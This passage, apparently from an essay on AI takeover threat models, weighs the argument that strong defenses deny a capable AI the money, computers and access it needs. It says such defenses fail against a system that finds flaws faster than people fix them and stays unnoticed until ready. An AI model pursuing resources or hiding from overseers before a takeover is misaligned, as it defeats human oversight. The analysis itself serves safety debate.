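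Kapoor and colleagues could answer that even a very capable AI needs money, computers and access, and that strong defenses make all of these harder to get. Each failed attempt also gives people a chance to notice the AI. This is a good answer for systems of roughly human ability, such as the agents behind the break-ins of 2026, and strong defenses might also defeat a takeover attempt by a somewhat stronger system. They offer much less protection against a system that can find flaws faster than people repair them, especially if it can avoid notice until it is ready. Against such a system, the other two layers could fail almost as soon as prevention did.
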